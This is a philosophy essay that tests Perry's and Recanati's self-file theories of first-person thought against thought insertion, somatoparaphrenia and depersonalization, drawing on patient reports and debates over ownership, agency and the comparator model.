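# Thought insertion, somatoparaphrenia and depersonalization as tests of self-file theories

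## The self-file: what goes into it, what it does and how it could fail

A self-file theory is an account of what it takes to think of oneself as "I". On this account, a person keeps a mental file on herself, much as she keeps one on her mother or the town where she lives. The file on herself differs from the others in how information gets into it and what it leads her to do. It takes in hunger, itches, the felt position of a leg and awareness of her own thoughts, and it leads her to eat, scratch and shift the leg. The American philosopher John Perry has worked on the idea since 1990 under the name "self-notion", and the French philosopher François Recanati developed another version, the "SELF file". The term "self-file" covers both.

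Three disorders bear on the theory because in each, something that usually accompanies such information seems to be missing. In thought insertion, a person reports or believes that some of the thoughts in her mind are someone else's. In somatoparaphrenia, which usually follows damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, a person has the delusion that one of her limbs is not hers. In depersonalization, a person feels detached from her body, her mental states or her self, usually without any delusion about them. Whether these disorders count against self-file theories depends on what the theories predict. Neither Perry nor Recanati built his theory with patients in mind, so those predictions have to be worked out.

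### What an amnesiac still knows

*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) introduces the idea through a soldier called Elwood Fritchey, a character adapted from the work of the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. Elwood performs heroic deeds in a battle, then suffers an injury that leaves him unable to remember his past, loses his dog tags and wanders off. He ends up in a military hospital where nobody can work out who he is. (The army's records wrongly list his blue eyes as brown.) Someone hands him a list of all the soldiers in the battle, with a few facts about each, and he cannot say which one he is.

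Then a nurse comes in with a tray of food, and Elwood says that he is hungry. He knows who is hungry, whose mouth the food has to go into to stop the hunger, and whose arms will move when he decides to reach for the tray, and he doesn't need to know his name or history to know any of this.

Elwood has kept his self-informative channels, the ways of getting information that normally tell a subject only about herself. *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen, 2012) gives Perry's definition. A state S is a normally self-informative way of knowing that one is F when someone's being in S normally carries the information that she herself is F and normally carries no information that anybody else is. Feeling hungry meets both conditions, but reading that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska, does not, because anyone who reads it can learn the same fact about him. When Elwood reads it in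 the hospital, he learns a fact about himself but still has no idea where he was born.

Vision is harder to classify. Perry treats the external senses as ways of finding out about other things, but a man who sees a nurse with a tray also learns that there is a nurse in front of *him*. Van Leeuwen admits to some looseness here and chooses the broad reading, which counts looking around as a self-informative way of learning where one is. The choice makes no difference for hunger, but it matters more for limbs, which a person can both feel and see.

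The outputs are self-effecting actions, ways of acting that normally affect the agent herself. For example, each of us has a way of scratching a back that we use only on our own. Perry imagines Elwood and another patient, Ellen, in a bar, each with a mug of beer in front of them. They make the same movements, and each gets a drink for themselves. One kind of perceptual state leads to one kind of movement, and the result suits whoever is in that state, which Perry calls efficiency. The perception doesn't have to represent the perceiver. Van Leeuwen's example is a cat that sees a mouse and knows how far to pounce. The distance is from the cat, but the cat isn't part of what she sees. Perry (1998), in *Myself and "I"*, calls this agent-relative knowledge, and holds that an agent can have it without any idea of herself.

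### The folder

Perry thinks a file is needed because most animals have to combine information from several senses, keep it for at least a short time, and act on all of it together. He calls the resulting collection a primitive self-notion, as long as everything in it came through self-informative channels. He compares this notion to a file folder that holds the items. It is not an extra idea that they all share. Elwood's folder starts to fill on his first day with the information that he had food yesterday, that nurses bring it, and that they will probably go on bringing it.

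Most people have something richer, which Perry calls a self-notion. It also includes what a person learns about herself by the methods she would use to learn about anyone else. Before the battle, Elwood could read on the barracks bulletin board that Elwood Fritchey had kitchen duty. If he also felt hungry, he would know that he was both hungry and on duty. Mirrors work the same way. Most animals do nothing with their reflection, but chimpanzees and some birds can combine what they see in a mirror with what they feel, and act on both. This is how Perry understands success in the psychologist Gordon Gallup's mirror test.

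In a famous example of the failure to make such a connection, the physicist Ernst Mach got on a bus, saw a shabby pedagogue at the far end, and only later realized that he was looking into a mirror. In *The Self*, Perry (1998) considers how Mach would check for lint. While the confusion lasts, Mach would have to walk down the bus to see whether the pedagogue has lint on his vest. To check his own vest, he only has to lower his head, and the brush of the hand he would use to remove lint works only on that vest. Mach has two files about one man, but only one is connected to these ways of finding out and acting.

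Perry also explains in that essay why a self-file can last. The role of being identical with oneself has the same occupant for life, so whatever a person files under "I" at different times can stay in the same file. Roles such as "here" and "the person I am talking to" have different occupants at different times, so information filed under them cannot safely be combined. Someone who thinks in Tokyo on Tuesday that Japanese is the official language here, and in Palo Alto on Friday that Senator Stanford used to live near here, should not conclude that both are true of one place.

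Perry's paper *Self-notions* (1990) defines a self-notion as the repository for information gained in normally self-informative ways and the motivator of the matching actions. Van Leeuwen adds that something is a self-notion partly because its ideas about bodily posture come at least partly from the felt position of the limbs, and partly because it fills the agent's place in the desires that lead someone to lift a cup to her lips, scratch, or wrap herself in a blanket. Creatures that didn't scratch their own itches would need a different list. The definition isn't circular, because one can identify these ways of gaining information and these actions without already knowing what a self-notion is. It also makes no use of how anything feels. Van Leeuwen stresses instead that the state providing the information is a state of the person it is about, and that the creature's build ensures this.

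### Crossed nerves

Perry includes the word "normally" in all these formulations because of a case he imagines. A mad scientist sits behind two people at the cinema and connects the nerves from each one's stomach to the other's brain, so each feels fuller as the other eats.

Call them Ann and Ben, and suppose that Ann is eating. Ben feels full through the channel that ordinarily informs him about his own stomach, so the feeling goes into his self-file. He believes that he is full and turns down dinner, though he has eaten nothing all day. The belief is false, but the file has handled this item as it handles every other. If Perry had defined a self-informative channel as one that always informs a person about herself, the scientist's wiring would have shown that nobody has one. Because his definition says "normally", the channel still qualifies, but this raises the question of what could count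 against the theory. Perry wonders whether introspection needs the qualifier too. His imaginary scientists have not yet found a way for one person to know another's thoughts by introspection, but he allows that they might.

Ben mistakes Ann's fullness for his own, so his file includes something it shouldn't. People with thought insertion or somatoparaphrenia make the opposite mistake by disowning something that by ordinary standards is theirs. The one malfunction that Perry describes in detail therefore cannot serve as a model for either disorder.

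### What makes the file about its owner

Recanati (2012) developed a general theory of thought about particular things, in which the file on oneself is one among many. In *Conversation with François Recanati* (Belleri and Palmira, 2014), he explains that people think about objects by standing in "epistemically rewarding" relations to them, which open an information channel between the mind and the object. Each file stores what comes through such a channel. What a file refers to depends on the relation, not on the contents. *Some Observations on François Recanati's Mental Files* (Coliva and Belleri, 2013) illustrates this with a man who looks at Mont Blanc without recognizing it and opens a file on the mountain he sees. Even if he writes in the file that this is the tallest mountain in the world, the file is still about Mont Blanc, because that is what he is looking at.

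To identify the relation that the SELF file exploits, Coliva and Belleri first consider the channels through which a person gets information about herself: felt bodily position, perception of where she is, memory, and immediate knowledge of her own mental states. They object that most of these channels carry information about her only contingently. In a case like Ben's they carry information about somebody else, so a file that must be about its owner in all circumstances cannot rest on them. They propose instead that the SELF file depends on the subject's relation to the thinker of the present thought.

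Recanati (2013) replies in *Mental Files* that the objection conflates the relation behind the SELF file, which is identity, with the channels, which are the ways of gaining information that normally go with being identical to someone. The channels can fail without affecting the identity, so Ben's file is still about Ben even though it contains a falsehood about him. This seems right as a defence of the file's reference. But it also implies, though Recanati does not dwell on this, that if the channels do not determine whom the file is about, then no fault in them, however bizarre, can be a fault of reference.

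Campbell (2004), in *What is it to know what 'I' refers to?*, similarly distinguishes the reference of "I" from its conceptual role, which consists of the procedures a person uses to check judgements containing the term and the actions she bases on them. For Campbell, Perry's channels and the actions that go with them are part of conceptual role. For reference, most philosophers accept a rule that Palmira describes as commonplace, that any first-person thought is about whoever thinks it. The rule includes no condition about hunger or itches, so a person could check her "I"-judgements in a disordered way, or fail to act on them, and still mean herself by the word.

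Recanati also divides the self-file in two. The more basic "proto-file", which he writes SELF*, is nonconceptual, accepts only information gained from the inside, and guides action. The SELF file proper is a concept that accepts information from any source and is used in explicit thought. Perry's primitive and fuller self-notions differ along similar lines, but in his account the fuller notion develops from the primitive one and continues to motivate the same actions.

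Between bodily experience and the explicit thought, Recanati places a step that he calls reflection. When someone feels that her legs are crossed, the content of the experience does not specify whose legs they are. It does not have to, because an experience of this type can only concern the body of the person who has it. Reflection takes her from there to "my legs are crossed" with no new evidence, as one passes from "it is raining" to "it is raining here". (Such judgements have what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification: their grounds leave no room for being right that someone's legs are crossed and wrong about who.)

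### The parts and their failures

Together, these accounts describe four components of a self-file. The disorders suggest a fifth, which marks items as one's own. The last column of the table shows what to expect if one component failed while the others kept working.

| Component | What it does | If it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Bring in the person's own hunger, posture, thoughts | She does not know how things stand with her and has to look or ask; if the wiring is crossed, she believes something false about herself |
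| Store | Keeps the items together, so that they can combine | Hunger and the sight of food each have their own effect, but she does not act on the two together; or, like Elwood, she loses the old items and collects new ones |
| Link to action | Leads from "I am hungry" to eating | She knows that she is hungry and does not reach for the food |
| Reference | Makes the file about her | She thinks "I" and means someone else, which Recanati's account rules out |
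| Marking | Tags an item as her own, or as her own product | She has the item and denies that it is hers, or it does not feel like hers |

Perry's account has no separate step for marking information as the person's own. Information that comes in through a self-informative channel goes into the self-file, and being there is all it takes for an item to be the person's own. Perry writes that if he knows by introspection that some thinking is going on, then he knows that he is thinking. He attaches "I" to the thinking he notices, with no further step at which he might check whose it is.

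The remark also omits a distinction that matters for thought insertion. "I am thinking" can mean that a thought is occurring in my mind, which makes me its recipient, or that I am producing it, which makes me its author. Perry does not need this distinction. His examples of self-effecting action are all bodily (eating, drinking, scratching, brushing off lint), so the file has no obvious entry for recording that a person produced a thought.

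Suppose someone is aware of a thought by introspection and sincerely denies that it is hers. Perry's account as it stands gives no reason to expect this. A defender could say that the introspective channel was not working, but then it is hard to explain how she knows of the thought at all. Alternatively, the defender could say that she puts the thought in her self-file as usual and then forms a conflicting belief about where it came from. That would preserve the theory by locating the disorder in her reasoning rather than in her self-file.

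Perry has more room to explain how someone could disown a limb, because he can use a picture of the mind as a three-storey building, which Van Leeuwen takes from Perry's earlier work. The ground floor holds temporary files for whatever a person is currently perceiving, and the top floor holds lasting files on people and things. The middle floor holds the wiring. When a temporary file and a lasting one are similar enough, a plug goes into a socket and information flows both ways. If someone sees her own arm lying on the bed, the arm could get its own temporary file, and the plug that should connect that file to her self-notion could stay out. She would then treat the arm as a stranger's, much as Mach did with the man in the mirror. But this explains only a failure to recognize an arm by sight. A touch that she feels in the arm comes through a self-informative channel, and Perry's account implies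 that she will automatically file it as hers.

In Recanati's version, the self-file could fail at more points. If reflection failed while experience and the proto-file went on working, a person would shift an uncomfortable leg and pull her hand from a flame, but would not form the thought that the leg or the hand was hers. This would explain a missing attribution of ownership, but not a denial. Recanati's account of splitting files might explain a denial. Someone who hears a bird and sees a bird, and takes them to be the same bird, treats two files as a single composite. If she discovers that there are two birds, she can easily separate the files again because each draws on its own sense. He thinks that people can treat the SELF file in a similar way, giving weight to some channels and bracketing others, and cites Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?", in which a man's brain is separated from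 his body. A patient could perhaps bracket everything that reaches her from one arm and keep it in a separate file on "that arm". Recanati does not apply the idea to patients, and it does not explain why anyone would start bracketing.

Recanati allows no such freedom with thoughts. The SELF file refers to the subject in whose thinking it occurs, and subjects are "attuned" to this rule, meaning that they follow it without having to represent it. He concludes that it would be "incoherent" for a reflective subject to disown her own occurrent thoughts. This seems to rule out thought insertion unless the patient is not reflective in the relevant sense, has lost the attunement, or is denying that she produced the thought. The rule of reference does not make that last denial incoherent. Whether thought insertion counts against his account therefore depends largely on exactly what patients accept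 and what they deny.

The two theories differ more sharply over the link to action. Perry defines the self-notion as both repository and motivator, but his definition does not settle whether a file that filled only one of these roles would still be a self-notion. For example, a file might keep collecting information about a person's hungers and itches but no longer move her to do anything about them. Recanati assigns action to the proto-file and explicit thought to the SELF file, so he should expect that one can be impaired without the other.

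Perry's definition takes no account of how states feel, so someone could lose every sense that her thoughts and movements belong to her and keep her self-notion whole. She would still say "I am hungry", mean herself, and eat. The theory therefore seems fairly compatible with depersonalization, but it does not describe the feeling of strangeness or help explain the disorder.

### Single and double dissociation

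Neuropsychologists use dissociations in patients to infer what parts a mind has. In a single dissociation, someone has function A without function B. For instance, some people with brain damage recognize everyday objects but not faces. This could be because the brain handles the two separately, or because telling faces apart is harder, so general damage affects it first. Other patients recognize faces but not objects, which makes the second explanation less plausible. Such a pair of cases is called a double dissociation, and it is much better evidence than a single dissociation that neither function depends on the other.

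For the marking of ownership, the pair would be a person who has an item through a self-informative channel and disowns it, and a person who claims a limb or a thought as her own although no such channel gives her any information about it. Ben does not qualify, since his channel does give him information, though about a stomach that isn't his. Someone who had merely worked out from a hospital chart that a certain arm must be hers would not help much either, because Perry's fuller self-notion includes such conclusions anyway, and they can be mistaken like any others.

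A dissociation can be informative even if it runs in only one direction. Elwood has primitive self-knowledge without his biography. He is invented, so he isn't evidence, but his condition makes sense. Van Leeuwen describes the reverse: a person who remembers everything about Neil Van Leeuwen's life, and a good deal about a colleague's, but has forgotten which of the two she is. As far as he knows, this form of amnesia never occurs, and he takes its absence as support for Perry. Memories of one's own past include visual memories, which place the person remembering at the point from which she saw things, so remembering a biography in this way involves the self-notion. The argument relies on the lack of reported cases, and people may not have looked for any. If the pattern holds, the richer file depends on the primitive one and not the other way round. Ownership could be similar. If some people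 disown what reaches them through a self-informative channel, and nobody feels as her own what no such channel delivers, then marking something as one's own would be a separate step from filing it but would still depend on those channels.

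## What people with thought insertion accept and what they deny

In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor published a patient's account that philosophers have quoted ever since. The patient says she looks out of the window and thinks that the garden looks nice and the grass looks cool, but then the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter of the time, "come into my mind". She says that only his thoughts are there, and that he treats her mind like a screen and flashes his thoughts onto it like a picture.

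This patient says "I think" when she reports her thoughts about the garden, and she calls the mind that Andrews's thoughts come into "my mind". Nothing suggests that she means anyone else by "I" or "my". She denies only that the thoughts from Andrews are hers. That could mean that she is not the one having them, or only that she did not produce them.

The other famous report appears in a 1992 book by the psychologist Christopher Frith. The patient says that thoughts such as "Kill God" enter their mind and describes this as "just like my mind working, but it isn't". The patient says the thoughts belong to "this chap, Chris".

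Other patients are less definite. *On Thought Insertion* (Hoerl, 2001) quotes two of them from Allison-Bolger's collection. One woman says that a thought sometimes seemed to be her own, "but I don't get the feeling that it is". She says her own thoughts might have the same content, but they feel different. When asked whether she had other people's thoughts put inside her head, she replied that possibly she did, but she didn't think of them in that way. The other patient describes a light feeling, as though he were actually thinking the thought, or rather receiving it. He wonders whether it is him, then decides, "I don't think that was mine".

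Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi (2019), in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, add cases from clinical practice. A woman gets thoughts about death that she says are not her own, but she can't work out whose they are. A man denied that anyone was inserting thoughts into his head, but it emerged later in the interview that he had alien thoughts. They had probably seemed to him to be simply there, without having entered from anywhere. Hoerl observes that patients are typically much surer that a thought is not theirs than they are about how anyone else is involved.

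### Intrusive thoughts, broadcast thoughts and voices

Most people have had thoughts that they neither wanted nor chose. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, such thoughts keep coming back, and trying to suppress them makes them more frequent. The person may feel entirely passive, but she still takes the thoughts to be hers. Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, points out that this is why they frighten her. A loving parent who has a thought of harming her child may worry about what it reveals about her. She would have much less reason to worry if she took the thought to be someone else's.

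Psychiatrists also distinguish inserted thoughts from controlled ones. A patient with controlled thoughts believes somebody else is directing her thinking but may still say the thoughts are hers.

In thought broadcasting, the patient feels that other people can hear or otherwise access her thoughts, but she doesn't dispute that the thoughts are hers. A patient with thought insertion instead feels that someone else's thoughts have entered her mind.

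Heard voices are harder to separate from inserted thoughts. A voice that seems to come from across the room is clearly not an inserted thought, but many voices seem internal. In one study of people who hear voices, 49% heard them through their ears, 38% heard them internally and 12% heard them in both ways. In another, 71% heard only internal voices. Some internal voices have no sound. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day (2015), in *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*, set out three possibilities. Soundless voices and inserted thoughts could be the same experience described in two ways, variants of one experience that differ in how much they resemble hearing, or separate phenomena that need separate explanations. About 75% of people with schizophrenia hear voices, whereas Billon estimates that about a fifth have inserted thoughts at some point. The gap fits the third possibility best, but it would also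 arise if most people who had the same strange experience called it a "voice".

### Whose mind, and whose doing

The philosophers Lynn Stephens and George Graham reconcile "my mind" with "his thoughts" by separating two senses that usually go together: subjectivity, the sense of being the subject in whom a mental event takes place, and agency, the sense of being the one who carries it out. On their reading, Mellor's patient has kept her sense of subjectivity but lost her sense of agency. They favour this reading partly because they find it unintelligible that anyone could be aware of a thought by introspection and fail to realize that it was occurring in her own mind. They think the patient still knows where the boundaries of her mind are, and feels that something alien has crossed them.

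Shaun Gallagher draws a similar line between ownership and agency. He objects that Stephens and Graham make the sense of agency depend on reflection, as if the patient had to examine the thought before she could find it alien. He places both ownership and agency in experience, before any reflection. On his view, when Mellor's patient denies that she produced Andrews's thoughts, she is reporting what she experiences, not drawing a conclusion from it. By "ownership", Gallagher means that the patient experiences a thought as falling within the boundaries of her mind. In that sense she owns Andrews's thoughts, although she refuses to make the ownership attribution "this thought is mine".

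Campbell avoids this awkwardness by treating authorship as part of what makes a thought fully one's own. For him, a person authors a thought if her long-standing beliefs and desires produced it. Mellor's patient receives a thought, since it occurs in her mind, but she takes Andrews to be its author. Campbell can accept that she means it when she says the thought is Andrews's, because one part of ownership seems to her to be missing. Gallagher, by contrast, has to interpret "not mine" as "mine, but not my doing".

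Billon has the same objection to all three accounts. Someone with obsessional thoughts has little or no sense of agency over them and still calls them hers, so losing that sense can't be enough to make a person disown a thought. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* reports an answer from Vosgerau and Voss, who distinguish control over a thought from authorship of it. People control neither their intrusive thoughts nor their inserted ones, but only inserted thoughts seem to have another author. This fits the worried parent, who can't stop the thought and is afraid because she believes it came from her. But authorship then has to mean something like taking oneself to be the source, rather than just a feeling of doing something, since intrusive thoughts hardly come with that feeling.

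Controlled thoughts are a harder case, because the patient believes another agent is controlling her thoughts but may still say that they are hers. A defender of authorship could reply that I am still the one thinking a thought that somebody makes me think, much as I am still the one raising my arm when somebody makes me raise it. An inserted thought would then be one that somebody else has thought for me. This position is coherent, but it needs a finer distinction than the phrase "sense of agency" suggests.

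Bortolotti and Broome (2009) argue in *A role for ownership and authorship in the analysis of thought insertion* that patients typically lack both ownership and authorship of the inserted thought, because they do not ascribe it to themselves. On this account, a patient who says the thought is in "my mind" is reporting where she finds it, not whether she owns it.

### Aware of the thought, of herself, or of the thought as hers

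Guillot (2016) argues in *I Me Mine* that philosophers have been using one family of terms for three different things. For-me-ness is the special awareness that only the subject has of her experience, just by having it. Me-ness is the awareness of herself that she gains in having it. Mineness is her awareness of herself *as* having it. In Guillot's notation, where *s* is the subject and *x* is her experience, for-me-ness is the relation R₁(*s*, *x*), me-ness is R₂(*s*, *s*) and mineness is R₃(*s*, [R₁(*s*, *x*)]). Mineness therefore relates the subject to the fact that the experience is given to her. Nothing in the definitions guarantees that someone aware of an experience is also aware of that fact.

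Mellor's patient is aware of Andrews's thoughts in a way that nobody else is, so for-me-ness seems to be present. She is also aware of herself, at least as the person whose mind he is using, though her words don't show whether this awareness is part of how the thoughts feel. She says that the thoughts come into *her* mind, so she evidently knows that she is the one having them. If mineness is missing in thought insertion, as Guillot suggests it may be, she must know this without feeling it. The woman in Hoerl's paper says something close to this when she reports that the thought seems to be her own but she doesn't get the feeling that it is.

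### Is an inserted thought still "for me"?

Billon thinks most accounts leave too much of ordinary experience intact in thought insertion. He uses "subjectivity" for the way a conscious thought appears, from the inside, to be mine. This is closer to Guillot's mineness than to what Stephens and Graham mean by "subjectivity". He takes patients' reports literally, so if a patient says that a thought is not hers, he concludes that it lacks subjectivity.

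Billon argues that his opponents rely on an inference they rarely spell out. The patient says that the thought is in her, so it seems to her to be in her, and therefore it must seem to her to be hers. Billon rejects only the last step. He suggests that a thought seems to be in me if I don't have to move around to become aware of it and can't escape it by walking away. The ringing of tinnitus is like this, and nobody takes the ringing for one of her own mental states. We can also imagine a small screen inside someone's skull that shows her another person's thoughts. These would be in her, and available to her at any moment, but they wouldn't seem to be hers. Billon also finds his opponents' interpretation of the patients odd, because if you wanted to tell someone that a thought was yours but that you hadn't produced it, you would hardly say that it wasn't yours.

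This leaves Billon with a problem, because he also wants to keep the principle that every conscious thought seems to be the thinker's own. He answers that inserted thoughts are not conscious in the full sense. There is nothing it is like to think them, and the patient knows about them only by reflection, roughly as she would know about a sentence she read or heard somebody else speak. *Agency and Anxiety* replies that the sense of agency is still involved. If I come upon a meaningful thought and have no feeling of the thinking that led to it, it will seem to be a thought I didn't think. That is plausible, but Billon can accept it and say that the loss of ownership comes first, so that the patient has no sense of having produced the thought because it doesn't feel like hers in any way.

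Henriksen and colleagues hold that every experience has for-me-ness, including the experience of an inserted thought. They point to the patients' distress. Other people's thoughts are usually harmless while they stay in other people's heads, but inserted thoughts are present in the patient's own mind, and nobody else can come across them as they might a table. Henriksen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Miri Albahari. A person has personal ownership of a thought if they identify themselves as its owner, while perspectival ownership only requires that the thought appear to them in a way it can't appear to anyone else. A patient can reject personal ownership of a thought and still have perspectival ownership of it.

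Henriksen and colleagues do not conclude that for-me-ness is undamaged. People with schizophrenia often describe a growing distance from their own thoughts before they have delusions about them. One patient saw his thoughts as images or as subtitles on a film, and compared this to watching television from two metres away. Another described looking out from a point behind the eyes and seeing the skull at the edge of the visual field. Henriksen and colleagues compare the disturbance to red syrup, which colours all the water it is mixed with, although the water is still water. They prefer this comparison to one used by some philosophers, who picture for-me-ness as the heart of an artichoke, which survives intact when the outer leaves are damaged.

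These descriptions are good evidence that the illness changes how the patient experiences things in general, but weaker evidence about inserted thoughts, because none of them compares an inserted thought with one that the patient accepts as her own. A disturbance that affects all experience does not explain why Mellor's patient disowns the thoughts she attributes to Andrews but accepts the ones about the garden.

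Much of Henriksen and colleagues' disagreement with Billon is verbal. He grants that the patient is easily aware of the thought and can't walk away from it, and they grant that it lacks the "warmth and intimacy" that William James found in our own present thoughts. But Billon's imaginary screen raises a problem for their argument. If Andrews's thoughts appeared on a screen in the patient's skull, only she would have the experience of seeing them, but the thoughts would still be his. So the fact that only she has an experience doesn't settle whose thought she is experiencing.

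### A thought without the thinking, or no thought at all

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson (2015), in *Thought Insertion Clarified*, build their account on a similar distinction. They point out that Mellor's report leaves it unclear whether Andrews is doing his thinking in the patient's mind or only putting the products there. In their view, patients experience the content of a thought, not an act of thinking, as alien. For the patient, having the thought "Kill God" is somewhere between thinking and perceiving. The thought seems to be present and to come from elsewhere, as a perceived thing does, but it still resembles a thought more than a sound.

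On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether the patient still owns the thought. When I look at a chair, I own my experience of the chair, but that doesn't make the chair part of my mind. The patient likewise owns an experience of the content "Kill God". Her denial that the thought is hers would be a fairly natural description of a very unusual experience.

Their main evidence comes from an internet questionnaire about voices and similar experiences, which they and several colleagues ran in 2013. The respondents they quote had diagnoses that included schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. One wrote that the voice inside her head was nothing like a real person talking and more like "another person's thoughts in my head". Another placed the experience at "some kind of border between thinking and hearing", and several compared it to telepathy. These answers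 show that some people describe the same experience both as a voice and as an alien thought. But the questionnaire was about voices, so it can't show that everyone with inserted thoughts has this kind of experience. Frith's patient and the man in Hoerl's paper don't sound much as if they are perceiving something. Frith's patient says that it is just like his mind working, and the man in Hoerl's paper feels as though he is actually thinking the thought.

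Patel (2024), in *Thought Insertion without Thought*, claims that the patient simulates the whole event of having someone else's thought put into her head, without having the thought she describes. If I dream that I am running a mile, the dream doesn't contain any running. In the same way, Patel argues, an episode in which Chris seems to insert the thought "Kill God" contains neither an insertion nor that thought.

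Part of Patel's case is that we have no good reason to believe that patients have the thoughts they describe as inserted. Patients speak as if they had the thought, but they also speak as if someone had inserted it, which nobody believes. We can't rely on how things seem to them either. Patel imagines a novelist so absorbed in imagining a woman plotting to murder her husband that she wonders whether she has been plotting to murder her own, when she has only been imagining it. Brain imaging provides little evidence. In a 2015 study by Walsh and colleagues, highly suggestible volunteers completed sentences after being told that an engineer would insert the endings into their minds, and activity in language areas of the brain fell. But the volunteers may only have been simulating having the thoughts.

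Patel argues that patients describe these episodes much as people describe dreams. The legal scholar Elyn Saks has written about ideas that came into her head and "belonged to the houses", but she does not believe that houses have ideas. Patel concludes that such a report can be true of an experience even if nothing it mentions, including the thought, exists.

If this is right, the patient is correct that she did not think "Kill God", though everyone else takes her to be wrong about this. Her mistake is to believe that the thought was in her mind at all.

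There are reasons to be cautious about Patel's argument. To show that a patient could truly report a thought that never occurred, Patel uses the remark by Mellor's patient that the garden looks nice. But the patient claims that thought as her own, so it is a poor guide to the ones she disowns. Dreamers also usually describe their dreams after waking, whereas Billon notes that inserted thoughts can occur in the middle of otherwise normal functioning. And even if Patel is right, the simulation is still going on in the patient's mind, and she doesn't recognize it as her own work.

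### What the reports can bear

Mathieson (2024), in *Schizophrenic Thought Insertion and Self-Experience*, complains that philosophers keep reusing the reports from Mellor and Frith and draw large conclusions from them without looking at the illness in which the experience occurs. Henriksen and colleagues make the same complaint, as do Ratcliffe and Wilkinson.

The choice of examples matters because the theories depend on their details. The image of the screen fits both Billon's account and the idea of a quasi-perceived content, but we can't tell whether the patient saw words in front of her or was only looking for a comparison. Both famous reports also name an inserter, and Mellor's patient says that there were no other thoughts in her mind. According to Henriksen and colleagues, that is rare. *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, citing Mellor, defines the symptom partly by the experience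 that the thoughts "have been put into one's mind", which is too narrow to include the man whose alien thoughts were simply there.

Even with a wider range of reports, we still have to decide how literally to take them. Billon argues that we should believe patients about whether a thought feels like theirs unless we have independent evidence against them. Some patients are otherwise rational and reject metaphorical interpretations of what they say, and he cites research that found their descriptions of themselves generally reliable. But that research concerned things such as patients' awareness of their symptoms and personality traits, which is rather different from judging whether a passing thought feels like one's own.

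Henriksen and colleagues have seen that taking patients' reports literally can be misleading. In one of their examples, a woman firmly denied hearing voices because she was convinced that the voices she heard belonged to real people on the other side of the globe. They add that patients giving such reports are usually trying to put something strange into words. A patient may begin by saying that it is *as if* someone else had produced her thoughts, and later drop the "as if".

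The man in Hoerl's paper is a problem for Billon's rule. He says he feels as though he is actually thinking the thought, but then says he doesn't think it was his. If we take both remarks at face value, the thought both felt like his and did not. He also says that "you judge it", which makes his denial sound more like a decision about something puzzling than a direct description of a feeling.

The reports show that patients can tell the alien thoughts from the rest, and that they can report thought insertion without naming an inserter. But the reports can't show whether "not mine" expresses a missing feeling of mineness, a missing sense of agency or a judgement about the thought, because patients don't use the words with those distinctions in mind. More reports of the same kind wouldn't settle this. An interviewer would have to ask patients to compare an inserted thought with an unwanted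 thought that they accept as their own.

### How the patient files the thought

Across the reports, patients fairly consistently locate the thought in their own minds but deny having produced it. According to Henriksen and colleagues, even people who have no sense of a thought entering from outside complain of thoughts that are not of their own making.

In self-file terms, the patient still gets information through the introspective channel, and at least some of it goes into her self-file. She can say what the thought is and that it came into *her* mind, but she won't add to the file that she thought it. Perry moves directly from knowing by introspection that some thinking is going on to "I am thinking", whereas the patient accepts that she is the thought's recipient but denies that she is its author. Recanati's charge of incoherence therefore does not apply to her, at least if she denies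 only authorship.

The mistake Mellor's patient makes also differs from that of Mach on the bus, who had no idea that what he saw concerned him. If she had put the thoughts only into a file on Eamonn Andrews, she would have no reason to complain that they were in her mind. The same thought appears in her file on him as something he thought and in her file on herself as something that happened to her.

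## Why a thought comes to be attributed to someone else

One patient attributed thoughts in her mind to the broadcaster Eamonn Andrews. She could have denied producing them without attributing them to anyone else, so a theory of thought insertion has to explain both the denial and the attribution. It should also explain why a patient disowns some thoughts but not others. Most theories explain one of these much better than the others.

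### From reaching for a cup to thinking about the grass

The best-known theory began as an account of movement. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm and a copy of the command to a system known as the forward model, which uses the copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive. If they match, the sensations seem weaker and she feels that she has moved her arm. A mismatch produces an error signal, which normally helps her correct the reach but could also give her the impression that something else moved her arm.

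Frith and his colleague John Done used this "comparator model" to explain delusions of control. *Agency and Anxiety* quotes a patient who says that people put a computer in his brain that makes him turn left or right. He doesn't doubt that he is the one turning. According to the model, his brain issues the commands to turn but fails to predict the results, so he feels as if somebody were steering him.

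In an experiment by Daprati and colleagues, people moved one hand while watching a screen that showed either that hand or someone else's. They mistook the other person's hand for their own in about 30% of cases. Patients with schizophrenia who had a history of delusions of control or hallucinations did so in 50 to 77% of cases. These patients were evidently worse at telling their own movements from other people's, but their mistake was the reverse of a delusion of control, in which a patient disowns their own movement. The philosopher Thor Grünbaum also objects that the participants moved on every trial, so a comparator should have given them the same sense of agency each time. He suggests that they may only have been judging what they saw on the screen.

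Frith extended the model to thoughts by treating thinking as something we do. The command is now an instruction to think, say, that the grass looks cool. The brain uses a copy of this instruction to predict the thought, and if the thought arrives as predicted, it seems to be the thinker's own. In Campbell's version, the instruction comes from the person's long-standing beliefs and desires. If the copy doesn't get through, the brain doesn't predict the thought, and the patient is aware of it without any sign that she produced it. In self-file terms, the introspective channel is working, but the thought lacks the tag that would mark it as her own product.

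*Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* collects several objections to this extension. One is that we don't usually intend to think a thought before we think it. If we had to, each intention would need an earlier one, and so on without end. I think this is the weakest objection, since a command doesn't have to be a conscious intention. People reach for their tea while working without first deciding to. And in Campbell's version the regress stops at beliefs and desires, which a person can have without thinking about them.

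The purpose of a comparator for thoughts is less clear. Someone who turns her head needs to know that the room isn't spinning, but she doesn't normally need to check whether a thought is hers. Thoughts also don't seem to have sensory consequences that a forward model could predict.

In *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, Langland-Hassan describes a reply he developed in earlier work. Inner speech, or talking silently to oneself, uses some of the same machinery as speaking aloud, including predictions about how the words will sound. If inserted thoughts are inner speech, a fault in this machinery could make them seem alien. The same fault could produce heard voices when the inner speech is more like sound and seems to come from outside the head.

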